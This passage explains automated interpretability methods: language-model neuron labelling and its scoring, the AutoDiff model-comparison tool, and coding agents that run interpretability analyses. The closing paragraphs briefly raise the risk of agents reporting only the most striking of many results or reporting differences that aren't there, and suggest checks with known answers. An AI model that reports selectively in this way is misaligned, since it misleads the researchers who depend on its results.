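Researchers have automated parts of the work because manual inspection is, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), impractical at the size of current models. In the usual method, a language model reads the texts that most activate a neuron or feature and writes a label. A second model sees only the label and predicts how strongly each token will activate the feature. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

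*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that in the study that introduced this method, GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but only about 1,000 labels (0.3%) scored 0.8 or higher. Some of the scores are probably low because many neurons respond to unrelated things that no short label could cover. A vague label may also score high if the predicting model is good at guessing patterns from it.

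Later researchers have also checked labels by asking people to rate them or by changing the feature and observing the model's output. Feldhus and Kopf report that labels are often too general and vary with the prompt and the model that writes them. A researcher who labels several layers should therefore use the same model and prompt for all of them, and label some features twice to see how much the wording changes by chance. Longer descriptions, such as those from natural language autoencoders, can also contain false claims.

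*AutoDiff* (Woo, 2025) automates the whole comparison between two versions of a model, such as a base model and a fine-tuned one. The program measures every feedforward neuron in both versions (458,752 per version for Llama-3.1-8B). It finds the neurons whose activations differ most, collects the texts that produce the largest differences, and groups the neurons into a searchable report.

Woo tested the method by deliberately changing GPT-2 Small, and the method found the changes without supervision. Measuring false alarms would also require testing pairs of models with no meaningful difference. In several adapted versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons the method selected matched the topics on which the models had become better or worse. This is only a correlation, because a neuron can change a great deal without causing the change in behaviour. The method also requires each neuron to have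 a counterpart in the other model, so it would not work for comparing Llama with Gemma.

### AI agents that run the analysis

Developers now expect AI agents to use these tools. Lin suggests that users tell their agent to work with interp-engine, which Neuronpedia built with AI assistance. Larson was developing a tool that has Claude write the code connecting a new architecture to TransformerLens. The developers of vLLM-Lens found that coding agents could add recording points fairly easily but struggled to reason about vLLM's internals.

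Both interp-engine and TransformerLens come with tests that compare a model's outputs with those from the original Hugging Face code. These tests can catch an agent that records the wrong activations, but not errors in the later analysis, such as including the first token in an average, using too few texts or picking the best of 1,344 layer pairs without correcting for chance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that fully automating current methods would still not explain models' behaviour satisfactorily, because the methods need to improve.

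Agents make it practical to run all 72 analyses, but they also make it easy to report only the most striking one, so the researcher should ask for the full set of results and the code. The researcher could also check the agent on comparisons with known answers, such as two copies of the same model under different names, a model with one planted change, or a similarity grid with its boundaries smoothed away, to see whether it reports differences or stages that aren't there.
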